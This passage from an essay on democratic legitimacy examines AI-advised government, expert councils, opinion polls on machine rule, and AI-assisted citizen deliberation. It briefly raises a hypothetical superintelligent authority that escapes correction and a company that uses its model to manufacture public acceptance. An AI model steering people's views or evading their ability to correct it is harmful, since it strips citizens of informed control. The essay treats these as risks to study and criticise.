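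A common objection to Lazar is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a well-understood one that works less well. He answers that doctors can test the drug in trials and generally want what their patients want. But no trial can show what a jailed defendant would have done if free, and a government's interests may differ from those of the people it governs. By this reasoning, opaque systems could still be acceptable where people can check the results, as with a flood forecast.

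Publishing more technical detail won't necessarily help. Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that ordinary people can't use it without experts to interpret it, who often work for the company that built the system. This kind of transparency therefore gives the experts more power over both officials and the public. Telling people what they could do to get a different result can pressure them into following advice that makes no sense to them. For example, parents whom an algorithm had flagged as a danger to their child would have little choice but to move house if it advised them to.

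Pamuk would make governments defend the system as a whole: why they set it up, what it aims at, how well it meets that aim, and who gains and loses. One of her cases is the algorithm that graded England's school-leavers in August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the exams. It relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students could see without reading any code that a brilliant pupil at a weak school would lose out. They protested, and the government dropped the algorithm four days after publishing the results.

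### Don't democracies already delegate?

Citizens don't understand most of what central banks, courts and drug regulators do, yet few people think this makes these bodies illegitimate. If democracies can legitimately give power to human experts, perhaps they can also give it to experts aided by AI.

Christiano argues that citizens should choose the aims of society, and that politicians, officials and experts should work out the means. A passenger can likewise tell a taxi driver where to go without knowing the route. Citizens keep control as long as the experts pursue the chosen aims, and Christiano relies on go-betweens to make sure they do. Some politicians understand some economics, some journalists understand some politicians, and rival experts expose one another's errors.

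It is often hard to separate aims from means. A country that chooses "full employment with low inflation" still has to decide how many jobs it would give up to lower inflation by a percentage point, and a policy that achieves that aim may involve something people hate. Christiano can answer that experts should bring such trade-offs back to the voters. With advanced AI, however, there might be thousands of these trade-offs a day, and whoever selected the few that reached the voters would have a great deal of power.

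The go-betweens are also at risk. Rost points out that democracies can delegate safely because they can watch the body they appoint, judge its performance and take the power back. He scores a hypothetical superintelligent authority on legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct it, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience, and it fails four of the six. Better institutions could perhaps limit its scope and make the arrangement resilient. But Rost sees no way for institutions to make up for reasons that citizens can't follow, or for a permanent gap in ability between ruler and ruled.

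Rost also notes that once-independent safeguards start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the authority. He is writing about rule by a machine, but the same would happen in a country whose judges, auditors and legislators all relied on a model that the ruling experts controlled.

Present democracies don't meet the standard perfectly either. The European Central Bank's mandate is in a treaty that all 27 member states would have to agree to change, so voters in any one country can do almost nothing about it. The bank's defenders usually say that its job is narrow, that it explains its decisions, and that anyone can compare inflation with its target. None of these defences would apply to a council of experts with power over investment, the police and the basic income.

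### Three possible governments

The objections are about whether citizens can understand and contest how their rulers use power, and whether they can dismiss those rulers. The table applies these tests to three arrangements that resemble scenarios described earlier.

| | Can citizens understand? | Can they contest? | Can they dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parliament that takes AI advice | Yes, if they and their members have independent advisers | Yes, through debate, courts and elections | Yes, and parliament can change its AI supplier |
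| An appointed council with a veto | Only if it has to publish its reasons | Only if another body can override it | Not before its members' terms end, if ever |
| Elections that decide only the size of handouts | The handouts, but not foreign policy or investment | Only the handouts | The politicians, but not the oligarchs |

A parliament that takes AI advice can be fully legitimate, since neither Estlund nor Lazar objects to advice. It loses that legitimacy if its members can no longer reject the advice in practice. Voters could have dismissed every member who passed the tax code that nobody had time to read, and the next parliament would have passed the same code. To be able to reject advice, members need time, a second opinion and a realistic alternative. Requiring an AI adviser from a different developer to criticize each bill publicly before it can pass would do more for legitimacy than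 further improving the original advice.

The council with a veto is close to Brennan's proposal. Its vetoes would affect people even though, as he can say, it commands nobody because it can only stop laws. If parliament voted to tax data centres and the council blocked the tax every year, the owners would keep getting richer under rules that most people had rejected. A veto can also extend to candidates. The supreme leader of Iran appoints half of the twelve members of the Guardian Council, which can reject laws as contrary to Islam or the constitution and also decides who may stand for election. In 2024 it let 6 of 80 applicants run for president.

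Constitutional courts have vetoes as well, and many democrats accept them. Judges have to give written reasons, they act only on cases that others bring, and a large enough majority can change the constitution. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them if the House of Commons insists. An expert council with only that power to delay might be worth having, because it could make elected representatives reconsider a reckless law but would leave the final decision to them.

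Elections over handouts look the most democratic of the three but may be the hardest to defend. Christiano's division of labour, with oligarchs as the experts, doesn't seem to justify them, because voters set the aims in that scheme and here they can't tell the investors what to aim at. On Pettit's view, voters would be like Nora, who has a generous allowance but can't overrule her husband.

### Do people accept rule by experts or machines?

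Many people tell pollsters they like the idea of expert rule. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports on surveys in 24 countries. In the median country, 58% thought it would be a good way to govern if "experts, not elected officials" made decisions according to what they thought best for the country. But the median for representative democracy was 77%, and Pew didn't ask people to choose between the two. In a country with exactly those figures, at least 35% of people would have to approve of both.

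Giving political power to machines has had some public support too. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving the seats to an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour and in China 75% were, while 60% of Americans were against. This support may reflect contempt for politicians more than faith in algorithms.

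Americans are more willing to let AI do particular jobs than to let it govern. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but about 60% thought it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

One experiment shows that people's answers can depend heavily on which features of AI they have in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr gave people short descriptions of AI used in tax, welfare and policing. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust but made people feel that citizens had less control. When the descriptions also stressed that the decisions were hard to assess, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell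 sharply. The researchers warn that early success could hide these drawbacks until a government depended on its AI systems.

Even overwhelming support wouldn't show that such a government had the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticize writers on automated decisions for often confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. The difference is clearest when rulers can produce acceptance themselves, as the company in *AI 2027* does with its public model. If approval created a right to rule, a government could give itself that right by buying a more persuasive model.

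Acceptance can also rest on a mistake. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which counts for little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Eighty per cent of citizens might support an expert council because they believe it reads their complaints, when it actually deletes them. Acceptance still matters, because people can't authorise a government they reject, and a government without support has to rely more on force. But informed support that people are free to withdraw is much better evidence of legitimacy than a good poll, and the usual way to test for such support is to hold an election that the government can lose.

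### Can AI help citizens decide for themselves?

Brennan's argument for rule by experts depends on voters knowing little and reasoning badly. If AI can help ordinary people reason well together, the argument for taking decisions away from them is weaker.

The largest test so far, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had more than 5,000 participants in Britain. People in small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements intended to win the whole group's support. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the top-ranked one, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points.

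However, participants never talked to one another, and their agreement had no practical consequences. People compromise more easily on wording than on who pays a tax. A mediator that writes for a group could also influence its views. The researchers found that the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms. This is reassuring about this model, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave if its owner wanted a particular result.

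Taiwan has gone beyond experiments. In March 2024 its digital ministry convened about 450 randomly chosen citizens online to discuss fake advertisements and other false information. AI helped to run the small groups and summarise their discussions. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to check who their advertisers are. Fraud was already very unpopular in Taiwan, so the law might well have passed without the assembly. But the assembly let legislators know what a cross-section of citizens thought after hearing the arguments, which an ordinary poll can't measure.

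Cities have tried to improve voting. Pournaras and colleagues describe Aarau in Switzerland, where residents voted on local projects under a method designed to spread the budget fairly among groups of voters. More projects won, and more voters got something they had supported. The researchers also describe proposals for AI tools that would turn official language into everyday speech and help people turn their own experience into arguments. Such tools would address a weakness of citizens' assemblies, where people who already talk like officials tend to do best.

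Citizens could also write the rules that AI follows. Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) thinks such a document makes the system's values easier to debate but gives the company no authority to choose them for everyone. He proposes that citizens draft a constitution through assemblies, hearings and online consultations. Every leading model in a country would have to use it, and special courts would apply it. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment, and it depends on models following the principles they are trained on. The proposal would also leave the models' individual decisions as opaque as before.

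Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, tried a small version in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and roughly half of the resulting list matched ideas in Anthropic's constitution. A model trained on the public's list did as well as the standard model on tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias. Anthropic chose the method, removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, and remained free to ignore the result. The exercise was therefore a useful consultation, but still an example of what Selznick called formal co-optation.

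People may also be reluctant to join deliberations that use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans, telling some about deliberation assisted by AI and others about deliberation run by people. The first group was less willing to take part and expected worse discussions. The effect was weaker among those who already saw AI as beneficial, so an AI-assisted assembly might be filled with people who like AI. Random selection doesn't solve this by itself, because those selected can refuse.

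The main weakness of deliberation, with or without AI, is that governments can ignore what citizens recommend. In 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, set up an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens on climate policy and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". They worked for nine months and made 149 proposals. The government then dropped some and weakened many others, and the citizens had no power to stop it.
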